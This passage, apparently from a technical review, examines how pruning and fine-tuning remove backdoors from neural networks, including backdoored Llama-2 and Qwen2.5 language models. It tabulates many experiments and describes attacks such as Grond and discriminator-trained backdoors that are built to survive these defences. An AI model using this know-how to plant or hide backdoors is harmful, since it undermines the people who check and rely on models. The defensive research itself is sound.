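| Convolutional | Convolutional only | 2 of 48 | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected only | 150 of 512 | 4.4 | 92.5 |

In the convolutional network, removing two neurons from the second layer weakened the backdoor more than removing 150 from the fully connected layer, and it reduced accuracy far less. Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most involved in detecting a simple trigger are in the early layers. By the time the trigger's signal reaches the fully connected layer, it may have spread over many neurons that also help to recognise digits.

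Those two neurons are 4.2% of the neurons in the convolutional layers but only 0.4% of the neurons in the whole network. The percentage would change again if we counted weights rather than neurons. In ResNet-18, a channel in the first block has 576 weights, while most channels in the last block have 4,608. Removing 233 channels could therefore remove about 1% of the network's 11 million weights if the channels were all in the first block, or nearly 10% if they were all in the last.

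### Attention heads in language models

Recent work on language models often measures how much has to be removed by counting attention heads. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads behind three backdoors in each of two seven-billion-parameter models. They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts. Then they ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with that average, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer became. They set the outputs of the heads with the largest effect to zero and tested the attack on triggered prompts.

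The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, by the number of heads removed. Each model has around 1,000 heads, so 32 heads are roughly 3% of the total.

| Model | What the trigger causes | None | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news category | 100 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
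| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news category | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

Removing about 3% of heads reduced attack success by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the paper's summary states this as a general result. Attack success fell below 5% in only one of them. In the other four, the backdoor may depend on more heads, on different heads, or on the MLP layers, which the method does not change.

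The head-removal table also does not show how well the models still answered ordinary prompts. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated the experiment for the fixed-refusal backdoor and added this measurement. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers to ordinary prompts began to get worse with two heads removed, when attack success on new prompts was still 99.2%. Removing 32 heads reduced attack success only to 74.2%. In Llama-2-7B, removing 32 heads appeared to reduce it to 65.2%, but many of the answers not counted as successful attacks were refusals in slightly different words. When those were included, the model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts.

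The effect of disabling a single head also depends on the method and on how the model was trained. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one head in certain critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced attack success by 38.2 to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. The researchers made the head attend almost equally to every word instead of setting its output to zero. They had also planted known backdoors in the model, which made different backdoors share the same pathways. One head may therefore have mattered more in this model than in an ordinary backdoored model.

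### Why a fraction is only an upper bound

Let k* be the smallest number of units whose removal satisfies both conditions for a backdoor-free subnetwork. A mask that satisfies them by removing k units proves that k* ≤ k, but k* may be much smaller. In Wu and Wang's convolutional network, the search over all layers removed eight neurons, although two were enough.

Proving that a mask is the smallest possible would require ruling out every smaller one. ResNet-18 has about 11.6 million pairs of neurons, and the number of larger sets grows so quickly that an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. Defenders also have little reason to look for the smallest mask if a larger one preserves accuracy. A large reported fraction of removed units is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is spread widely through the network, while a small fraction is stronger evidence that it depends on a few units,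 provided that the mask lowers attack success without collapsing clean accuracy. Otherwise, the mask gives no upper bound on how much of the network has to be removed.

The bound also applies only to the kind of unit and the layers that the search could prune. Removing two neurons from a convolutional layer is not comparable to removing 32 attention heads, and neither number can be used to predict how many individual weights one would have to remove.

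### The gap between the two collapses

Suppose a defender prunes units in a fixed order. Let p_S be the first fraction at which attack success falls to the limit τ, and p_A the first at which the loss of clean accuracy exceeds ε. If

p_S < p_A

then the network at p_S is backdoor-free. The gap p_A − p_S is the margin for error in deciding when to stop. A pruning order that reaches p_S at 70% and p_A at 85% is more useful than one that reaches p_S at 10% and p_A at 5%, even though it removes much more.

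In Liu and colleagues' speech network, the loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on whether the network had been trained to resist pruning. With the ordinary backdoor, pruning reduced attack success to 13% and lowered clean accuracy by 4%. When they trained the network to resist pruning, the same reduction in attack success lowered clean accuracy by 55%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy collapses first, somewhere between 90% and 99.95% sparsity, and the attack still works at 99.95%.

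*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a more gradual failure in a model that generates molecules. The researchers pruned the least active neurons, then fine-tuned the model on clean data. "Clean validity" is the share of chemically valid molecules among those the model generates without the trigger.

| Neurons pruned (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean validity (%) |
|---|---|---|
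| 20 | 67 | 97 |
| 30 | 54 | 86 |
| 40 | 47 | 55 |

At 10%, attack success was still 95%. The attack weakened as pruning continued, but the model became nearly useless before the backdoor was gone. This pruning order has no useful stopping point, although another order might have one.

Defenders usually stop pruning once accuracy has fallen by a set amount, so the fraction they report may reflect that limit more than the backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran adversarial neuron pruning on 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, allowing accuracy to fall by at most two points. Attack success still averaged 51% because the method pruned too little. The 3.49% in *DF-LoGiT* is likewise the point at which fine-pruning reached its accuracy limit, with the backdoor still in place.

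Pruning too much can make a removal look successful when it has only broken the network. An earlier version of Xu and colleagues' code reduced some networks to chance accuracy, and their test still counted these as successful removals. They now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its original level. Pruning too much can also make removal look like a failure if the attack is meant to make a detector miss objects. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, the success rate of such attacks kept rising as the researchers pruned more, probably because a damaged detector misses objects anyway.

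## How reliably are such masks found?

Most of the success rates given so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Those papers relied heavily on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and later tests on a wider range of networks gave much worse results.

In the 2025 paper that introduced invertible masks, Dunnett and colleagues compared seven pruning methods and three fine-tuning methods on 288 test cases, one for every combination of:

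- eight attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet, the input-aware attack, LF (a smooth, low-frequency pattern), SSBA (a faint pattern that a second network generates for each image) and BPP (which coarsens the image's colours)
- four architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3
- three datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet
- three poisoning rates: 1, 5 and 10%

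Each method received 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class (20, 100 or 1,000 in total on CIFAR-10). The table gives the median percentages for these three sample sizes, in that order. Accuracy loss and recovery shortfall are the ratios ARR and RDR defined earlier, so lower is better in every column.

| Method | Kind | Attack success | Accuracy loss | Recovery shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
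| Adversarial neuron pruning | Pruning | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| Adversarial weight masking | Pruning | 79.0 / 74.7 / 66.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.4 | 87.2 / 86.6 / 82.1 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | Pruning | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.2 / 93.3 / 89.6 |
| NFT | Pruning | 48.6 / 52.0 / 34.5 | 8.6 / 3.8 / 1.4 | 75.0 / 70.3 / 59.0 |
| FMP | Pruning | 76.7 / 59.0 / 32.0 | 5.4 / 3.3 / 0.4 | 90.5 / 80.6 / 55.7 |
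| Invertible masks | Pruning | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
| BTI-DBF | Fine-tuning | 4.6 / 2.4 / 1.9 | 26.0 / 14.7 / 7.8 | 56.4 / 45.2 / 24.4 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |
| SAU | Fine-tuning | 1.9 / 2.0 / 2.3 | 23.5 / 11.6 / 4.5 | 57.7 / 42.1 / 37.1 |

NFT learns its mask on mixtures of clean images, and FMP uses adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors. Among the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM perturbs the weights in the most harmful direction at each step to push training away from the backdoored solution. SAU trains the network to resist altered images that it and the original network misclassify in the same way. BTI-DBF starts with pruning, then trains a generator of triggered images and fine-tunes the network on those images.

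Invertible masks were the only pruning method to keep median attack success below 6% at every budget, but they lost more clean accuracy than the other pruning methods. For a network that starts at 93% accuracy, the median losses are about 16, 9 and 6 points. All three exceed the 4-point limit used earlier, but the losses with 10 or 100 images per class are within the looser limit of a tenth of the original accuracy. The other masks mostly lost little or no accuracy but left the backdoor working.

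Masks can also fail completely in some cases even when the median result is good. The researchers tested invertible masks with MobileNet on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. Attack success was below 5% at every clean-data budget for the BPP and input-aware attacks, but for BadNets it was 92.4% with the smallest clean set and still 63.0% with 100 images per class. On the three smaller datasets, BadNets' success rate with 100 images per class was between 0.5% and 9.5%. The researchers conclude that the method scales well, which the BPP and input-aware results support but the BadNets results do not.

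Fine-tuning did better when clean images were plentiful. With 100 per class, FT-SAM kept attack success low, had no median loss of accuracy and recovered the most triggered images of any method. With two per class, all three fine-tuning methods lost about a fifth or a quarter of the original accuracy and recovered fewer triggered images than invertible masks. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so it easily overfits a handful of images.

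### The same methods in their original papers

Three of the masking methods did far better in their original papers than in later tests, even though the original tests used fewer clean images per class. The original figures below are averages or ranges for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the later figures are medians over the 288 cases.

| Method | Original: images per class | Original: attack success (%) | Original: accuracy lost (points) | Later: images per class | Later: attack success (%) | Later: accuracy lost (%) |
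|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial weight masking | 1 | close to 0 | 10–18 | 2 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 50 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 100 | 80.6 | 0.0 |

Adversarial weight masking originally removed backdoors with a large loss of accuracy, and reconstructive neuron pruning was deliberately continued until accuracy had dropped by about 2%. In the later test, the typical network lost no accuracy, so these two methods probably changed it very little, which may explain their poor results.

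Settings that suit one architecture can prune almost nothing in another. In a 2024 survey of defences, Dunnett and colleagues point out one reason in adversarial weight masking. Its penalty on mask size sums the mask's entries rather than averaging them, so the same setting has a different strength in a larger network. The survey used settings from each method's authors or from BackdoorBench, a widely used toolkit for testing backdoor defences. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it may underestimate how well a method would work with settings chosen for each network.

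### Whether later methods beat fine-pruning

The 2024 survey tested 16 defences on the same kinds of network, with ten random draws of clean images at each budget, for a total of 122,236 runs. No later pruning method beat fine-pruning on all three medians for attack success, accuracy loss and recovery. Adversarial neuron pruning, channel Lipschitzness pruning and pruning by batch-normalisation statistics came close, as did NPD, which adds a small layer that scales channels up or down. Adversarial neuron pruning outperformed adversarial weight masking and reconstructive neuron pruning, which were both meant to improve on it.

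Invertible masks, which came a year later, had lower attack success and better recovery than fine-pruning at all three budgets, but lost more accuracy. Fine-pruning also retrains the network, so its strong results are weak evidence that good masks are easy to find.

Fine-pruning is not dependable either. The survey found a long tail of runs in which the attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning removed BadNets from all 11 networks they tested. But fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a distillation method called NAD together succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts against four other backdoors: Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojanNN, whose trigger alters the image's frequencies.

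According to the survey, the clean data budget, the attack and the dataset affected results most. Some of its findings run against expectations:

- Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks for most methods, while attacks whose trigger changes from image to image were easier on average than many attacks with a fixed trigger. (SSBA is an exception, since its trigger also changes.)
- Results for BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, varied a great deal for most methods.
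- Adversarial neuron pruning left higher attack success on MobileNet than on the other architectures, and channel Lipschitzness pruning lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet.
- Poisoning 1, 5 or 10% of the training images made little difference to most methods.

The last finding is consistent with the earlier experiment in which 250 poisoned images made a backdoor harder to remove than 5,000 did. Those 250 images were 0.5% of the training set, which is below the survey's range.

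Dunnett and colleagues suggest that many methods each rely on a pattern that researchers saw in a few backdoored networks. Channel Lipschitzness pruning, for example, assumes that the link between a channel's weights and its response to the trigger holds generally. The mixed results suggest that none of these patterns holds for every backdoor.

### How researchers test defences

Narrow testing helps explain why original results hold up so poorly. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that most defences were tested against one to five attacks, on about three datasets and one to three kinds of network. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Researchers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence for about 58% of the defences. This matters for pruning because attackers have designed backdoors to resist it.

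Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, using each defence's default settings. The experiments included neither fine-pruning nor adversarial neuron pruning, so they provide only indirect evidence about masks. Most defences that did well on handwritten digits failed on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These defences either left the attack working or reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing.

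Across ten runs of one experiment, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A single run can therefore mislead an experimenter, and the problem is worse for a defender, who sees only clean accuracy.

The attack itself may also fail to implant a reliable backdoor. In 3 of 11 WaNet networks that Xu and colleagues trained, attack success was only 37 to 75% before any defence, although clean accuracy looked normal. Testing a defence on one of those three would have made it look more effective than it was.

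### What a defence costs a network with no backdoor

Abad and colleagues recommend also running every defence on an unpoisoned network, a step that most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss. Xu and colleagues based a measurement on this recommendation in their October 2026 study. For each backdoored network, they trained a twin with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed. The twin was trained on at most ten poisoned images, and they used it only if its attack success rate was below 5%. They then applied the same defence to both networks.

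The accuracy that a twin loses is called the tare, after the weight of an empty container on a scale. SAU lowered the accuracy of BadNets networks by 1.39 points, but it lowered the accuracy of their twins by 2.70 points, even though the twins had no working backdoor to remove. The loss on the BadNets networks therefore can't be assumed to come from removing the backdoor.

A backdoored network can lose less accuracy than its twin because it may start lower. These BadNets networks started 2.06 points below their twins, and some defences pull networks towards a similar final accuracy wherever they start. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, backdoored CIFAR-10 networks differed by as much as 31 points before fine-tuning or NAD and by only 3.5 points afterwards. In such cases, the reported accuracy loss depends mostly on the starting accuracy. Subtracting the twin's loss therefore does not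 give the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, so Xu and colleagues report both losses without correction.

A flaw in BackdoorBench made this problem worse. Networks normally train with a learning rate that falls towards the end, which raises their final accuracy. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, the benchmark scheduled the first reduction for the 100th pass through the data, but training stopped at that point. These networks had unusually low accuracy, and fine-tuning them on clean data appeared to improve them.

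Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The figures are the average accuracy that the never-poisoned twins lost to fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. A negative number is a gain.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | −1.84 | 0.78 |
| BadNets | −2.08 | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule also affected removal. The same three defences removed BadNets in all 33 attempts when the learning rate fell during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it did not. How the attacker trained the network can therefore matter as much as the choice of trigger.

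The flaw may also have affected the 288-case comparison, which used BackdoorBench's default attack settings and included all three of these attacks. FT-SAM's median accuracy loss of zero may be partly due to poorly trained starting networks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FT-SAM raised the accuracy of WaNet twins by 2.14 points under the original schedule and lowered it by 1.09 points under the corrected one.

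Adversarial neuron pruning lowered accuracy by about 4 points more in BadNets networks than in their backdoor-free twins. Some of that difference could come from pruning units that serve both the backdoor and normal classification. But the benchmark sets this method's threshold by attack success, so the method probably prunes backdoored networks more heavily than their twins.

### Transformers

Dunnett and colleagues also tried invertible masks on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, trained on German traffic signs with 10% of the images poisoned. They masked embedding dimensions in each encoder block, the repeated unit of a transformer. They also dropped the term that controls how much the search prunes, because transformers tolerate heavy pruning. The medians, in per cent, are again for 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class.

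| Attack | Attack success | Accuracy loss | Recovery shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2 / 6.9 / 4.9 | 4.0 / 3.5 / 2.0 | 6.3 / 9.8 / 6.9 |
| BPP | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 2.2 / 1.6 | 7.3 / 9.1 / 8.3 |
| Input-aware | 67.4 / 73.4 / 67.3 | 3.1 / 2.7 / 1.9 | 67.8 / 73.5 / 67.4 |

The masks removed BPP almost completely and most of BadNets, with good recovery even from two images per class. The input-aware backdoor largely survived, even with fifty times as much clean data. On a ResNet trained on the same signs, masking channels had reduced this attack's success rate to 1.1%. The two tests differ in architecture, in the kind of unit masked and in the missing term, so the comparison does not show why the results differ. The trigger's signal may be spread over many embedding dimensions that ordinary features also use, which would make switching off single dimensions a poor way to remove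 it. Dunnett and colleagues suggest masking the matrices that compute attention instead.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT, a language model, on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The two attacks it tests use grammar or style as the trigger instead of particular words. HiddenKiller rewrites a sentence with a rare grammatical structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

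The best method against HiddenKiller scored each head by the size of the loss gradient for its key weights, summed over clean examples. It removed the lowest-scoring heads step by step until validation accuracy fell below 85%, then undid a little of the pruning. It then applied the mask to the original network and fine-tuned the remaining weights. This extends the dormant-unit assumption to attention heads, since the method first removes those that clean examples use least. The result depends on both the mask and the fine-tuning.

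The label flip rate below is the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive when they contained the trigger. Each method listed below is either the best of the six against at least one of the attacks or a baseline without pruning.

| Method | HiddenKiller (%) | StyleBkd (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
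| Gradient-based pruning, then fine-tuning | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning | 35.5 | 28.1 |

Pruning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but raising the learning rate helped about as much. The best pruning results were only 1.6 and 0.1 points lower than those from the higher learning rate, which varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Clean accuracy stayed between 91 and 93% throughout.

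None of these rates is close to the 5% limit, but that limit may not suit this test, because a model that never saw a poisoned review would also misclassify some negative reviews after such heavy rewriting. The paper does not measure how many. Chapagain and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of clean reviews and took a shift in their clusters as a sign that the backdoor was gone. A flip rate of almost a third seems inconsistent with that, unless most of the flips are errors that a model without a backdoor would also make.

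### Three causes of failure

A search might fail because of too little clean data, a badly chosen threshold, or a backdoor that is hard to isolate. Attack success stays high in all three cases, but changes to the experiment affect each cause differently.

Increasing the data from 2 to 100 images per class reduced median attack success from 51.4% to 16.7% after adversarial neuron pruning and from 76.7% to 32.0% after FMP, so both methods were short of data at 2 images per class. After reconstructive neuron pruning, median attack success rose from 71.1% to 80.6%, so that method's failures had some other cause.

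Pruning more units from the same ranking removed the backdoor from some networks, but no single pruning fraction would have been safe for all of them. In the earlier test, Xu and colleagues let adversarial neuron pruning lower accuracy by at most two points. Attack success then averaged 51% and was 96.5% in the worst case. The method removed the backdoor from only 3 of the 14 ResNet-18 networks, all backdoored with BadNets. Pruning a fixed 20% instead removed it from 5 of 8 networks, but destroyed 2 of the 8 and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. The two-point rule was therefore too cautious for some networks.

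The method cleared all 11 BadNets networks in BackdoorBench, where the threshold depends on attack success in the test set. But the networks and training recipes also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

The 14 networks were not especially resistant to backdoor removal. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from all 14 when it pruned 30% or 40% of the channels before retraining, and from 10 when it pruned 20%. Plain fine-tuning was even more sensitive to its settings, removing the backdoor from none of the networks at a learning rate of 0.01, one at 0.02 and all 14 at 0.05.

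A defender often can't tell from clean accuracy that a setting is wrong. In the earlier test of invertible masks, raising λ from 10 to 15 let the input-aware attack survive, but the accuracy loss rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%.

A backdoor that is hard to isolate should resist both remedies. The best test is a search that uses the true trigger. Blended was among the hardest attacks in the 2024 survey, but when Li, Yu and Yi searched with the true trigger, they found good masks for networks with Blended backdoors too. At least some of the failures against Blended therefore happened because the search missed a good mask that existed.

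The input-aware backdoor in the vision transformer is more likely to be hard to isolate, since it survived at every data budget. But Dunnett and colleagues did not repeat the search with the real trigger or with other kinds of unit, so a good mask may still exist in that network.

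## When has no such mask been found?

Several backdoors have no known good mask, including the input-aware backdoor that survived in a vision transformer. In most of the other cases, pruning ruined clean accuracy before it stopped the attack. None of the researchers tried every possible mask, so each result depends on which units they could remove and in what order. Attackers trained some of these networks to resist pruning, while others had ordinary backdoors.

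### Both tasks on the same channels

Liu and colleagues created the first such case to test their own defence, fine-pruning, which assumes that the backdoor uses channels that are inactive on clean inputs. To break this assumption, they trained face, speech and traffic-sign networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same few channels of the last convolutional layer. These were about 16% of the layer's channels in the face network, 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network. The remaining channels were decoys that were inactive on both kinds of input. Their weights matched those of a network trained without a backdoor, so they did not look suspicious.

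Pruning channels from least to most active starts with the decoys, whose removal has no effect, and then reaches the channels used for both clean classification and the backdoor. In the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before attack success began to fall. In the speech network, the two fell together, which explains the 55% loss of accuracy mentioned earlier. In the traffic-sign network, accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

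Retraining on clean data did much better. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defence | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Speech | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Traffic signs | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 82.0 | 87.4 |

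Liu and colleagues explain that clean inputs activate the shared channels, so fine-tuning changes the weights that carry the backdoor. The traffic-sign result supports this explanation, because fine-tuning alone left the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate at 92% but reduced the shared one's to 42%. The speech result does not support it. After fine-tuning, the shared backdoor still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 44% for the ordinary one.

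The speech network result is also a reason to doubt the decoy explanation. According to Liu and colleagues, the pruning step removes only decoys from these networks, and fine-tuning works as well on them as fine-pruning. If so, adding the pruning step should not have reduced attack success from 52% to zero. Pruning may have removed some channels that the backdoor used, or the smaller layer may have made retraining more effective.

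As in the earlier edge-detector example, a mask on a later layer might still separate the two tasks. Suppose a layer has two channels that output (4, 0) for clean images of one class and (0, 4) for clean images of another. The trigger makes both channels output 4. Neither channel is dormant, and removing either would make the network misclassify clean images of one class. But a unit in the next layer that adds the two outputs and subtracts 5 would be positive only for triggered images, so removing that unit would stop the attack without affecting clean images. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. In the speech network, two fully connected layers with 256 and 128 units come between that layer and the output layer, and nobody tested masks on them.

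A backdoor can also survive this pruning order without sharing a whole layer's channels. The two backdoor neurons in *DF-LoGiT* were active on clean images too, so fine-pruning reached its accuracy limit before removing them. The fine-tuning that followed restored accuracy but did not remove the backdoor. Pruning failed because the score ranked the wrong neurons first, even though the backdoor was about as concentrated as it could be. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports that fine-pruning also failed on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where no amount of pruning both kept clean accuracy high and reduced attack success.

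### Triggered inputs that look clean inside the network

Fine-pruning doesn't use the trigger, which might explain why it misses some backdoors. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri tested Wang and colleagues' pruning order, which does use the trigger and first removes the neurons whose average output changes most when it appears. They supplied the real trigger, a white square, so that no failure could be due to a poor reconstruction of it. They trained a VGG-19 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and pruned neurons in one hidden layer of each network.

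This pruning order failed on two of the four networks, even though nobody had tried to hide the backdoor. In the VGG traffic-sign network, early pruning lowered accuracy but not attack success, and accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone. Pruning also failed on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Tan and Shokri left these two networks out of their later pruning tests, so the results that follow come from networks where pruning had originally worked.

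One of these was the DenseNet traffic-sign network. Pruning had removed its backdoor completely but lowered its accuracy by about 8%. Tan and Shokri retrained it so that the neurons pruned in that test produced far smaller outputs, while signals kept following the same paths through the network. A tiny output can still determine the network's answer if the next layer gives it enough weight. But the change in these neurons' outputs was now tiny too, so the defence pruned clean neurons first, and accuracy collapsed while attack success rose.

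Removing clean neurons can help the attack. Suppose the backdoor adds 10 points to the target class's score on every triggered image. The clean neurons give the true class 8 points on some of these images and 12 on others, so the attack works only on the first group. If pruning removes half the clean neurons, the true class gets 4 or 6 points, and the attack works on both groups. Clean accuracy also falls, because the true class has a smaller lead over the other classes. Tan and Shokri likewise explain that the backdoor's signal becomes relatively stronger as clean neurons are removed.

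This network may still have had a usable mask. The neurons with the reduced outputs were those that pruning had removed from the ordinary version. If the retraining kept the backdoor in those neurons, as intended, switching them off should still stop the attack and lower accuracy by about the same 8%. That drop is more than the 4-point limit but within a tenth of the original accuracy. Tan and Shokri did not report this test.

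They also disguised backdoors in a more general way, by training the classifier against a discriminator. This is a small second network that learns to detect, from the hidden layer's outputs, whether an image contains the trigger. The classifier is trained to make this detection fail while still classifying clean images correctly and responding to the trigger. Pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor from the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the VGG had been trained against the discriminator, removing the backdoor reduced its accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

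It is less clear where the backdoor lies in this network. The target class in these experiments was birds (class 2 in CIFAR-10). If the last hidden layer represents a triggered truck just as it represents a clean bird, no neuron in that layer belongs to the backdoor alone, and removing the attack there would damage the network's ability to recognise birds. But some earlier part of the network must still distinguish a triggered truck from an ordinary one. Tan and Shokri did not prune several layers together or try fine-tuning against these backdoors, though they note that the pruned network would need significant retraining to regain its accuracy.

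### A backdoor spread over many channels

Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, used 12 existing attacks to backdoor ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then applied four pruning and five fine-tuning defences. Fine-pruning used 2,500 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning and reconstructive neuron pruning each used 500, and channel Lipschitzness pruning needed none.

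Each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine defences. The researchers count an attack as having failed if its success rate falls below 60%, which is lenient. By the stricter limits used earlier, a loss of 4 points of accuracy and an attack success rate of 5%, at least one pruning method succeeded against nine of the 12. The exceptions were:

- AdvDoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern computed to push images towards the target class. Fine-tuning with FT-SAM reduced its success rate to 1.2%.
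- Adap-blend, which is designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. A fine-tuning method called FST reduced its success rate to 1.2%.
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack. FT-SAM came closest to removing it, but its success rate was still 24.0%.

The researchers trace the weakness of the older attacks to a few prominent channels. They measured the trigger-activated change, defined earlier, in each of 512 channels and found much larger values in backdoored networks than in clean ones. They then pruned the channels with the largest values. For each of the ten older attacks they tested, some pruning threshold kept clean accuracy high and attack success low. So good masks existed for these networks, although finding them this way requires the real trigger.

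Their own attack, Grond, prevents such channels from forming. During training, it repeatedly weakens any channel that is unusually sensitive to its input, so the backdoor has to rely on many channels that each contribute a little. The trigger is a faint pattern that resembles features of the target class, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The table compares Grond with four of the older attacks, with 5% of the training images poisoned. All figures are percentages.

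| Attack and measure | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitzness pruning | Reconstructive neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, attack success | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| WaNet, attack success | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| AdvDoor, attack success | 100 | 98.7 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 44.6 |
| Narcissus, attack success | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
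| Grond, attack success | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 |
| Grond, clean accuracy | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 91.8 |

Poisoning fewer images made little difference. With 1% or 0.5% poisoned, Grond's success rate was still at least 84% after each pruning method.

Grond's resistance does not seem to come mainly from its trigger. The trigger resembles the target class, so it might push even a never-poisoned network towards that class, and no defence could then bring attack success close to zero. But AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class, and FT-SAM cut its success rate to 1.2%. The researchers also report that channel Lipschitzness pruning or FT-SAM could defend against the attack when networks were trained with Grond's trigger but without the step that tones down sensitive channels. The success of channel Lipschitzness pruning is unsurprising, since that step uses nearly the same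 sensitivity score. The failures of the other pruning methods are better evidence of how well the backdoor is hidden.

No pruning method lowered the Grond network's accuracy by more than 2 points, well short of the 4-point limit, so these defences may have pruned too little. Pruning with the real trigger is a stronger test. When the researchers removed the channels that Grond's trigger changed most, clean accuracy fell, and they found no threshold like those for the older attacks. They conclude that the backdoor is spread across the network. But ranking channels by change in output can miss a better mask, and the researchers did not use the real trigger to search for one, as Li, Yu and Yi did.

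They also added noise to the scales and shifts of the network's batch normalisation. Adversarial neuron pruning relies on backdoored networks making more errors than clean ones when their neurons are perturbed. But at the highest noise level, the Grond network's clean accuracy was 84.3%, against 82.4% for a clean network. Unlike the perturbations in adversarial neuron pruning, this noise was not chosen to cause as many errors as possible, but the result suggests why that method found little to remove.

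Unlike the shared backdoors of Liu and colleagues, Grond also survived most fine-tuning. On ResNet-18, the five fine-tuning methods left attack success between 80.1% and 99.9%. The lowest figure came from FT-SAM, which mainly shrinks unusually large weights. FT-SAM changed a few channels of a BadNets network a great deal, but no channels of the Grond network stood out in this way. Liu and colleagues had warned that because fine-tuning continues training from the attacker's weights, a backdoor might survive if the attacker found weights from which training on clean data would do little to remove it.

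The resistance was weaker on some other architectures. FT-SAM reduced Grond's success rate to 16.9% on one DenseNet and 2.2% on one InceptionNeXt, a recent convolutional network. The attacker had computed the InceptionNeXt trigger on a ResNet-18. When the trigger was computed on an InceptionNeXt instead, the success rate after FT-SAM was still 90.1%. In a variant of Grond that changes the labels of the poisoned images to the target class, FT-SAM removed the backdoor completely at a 5% poisoning rate, while channel Lipschitzness pruning left attack success at 100%. With only 0.5% poisoned, both methods left attack success above 97%.

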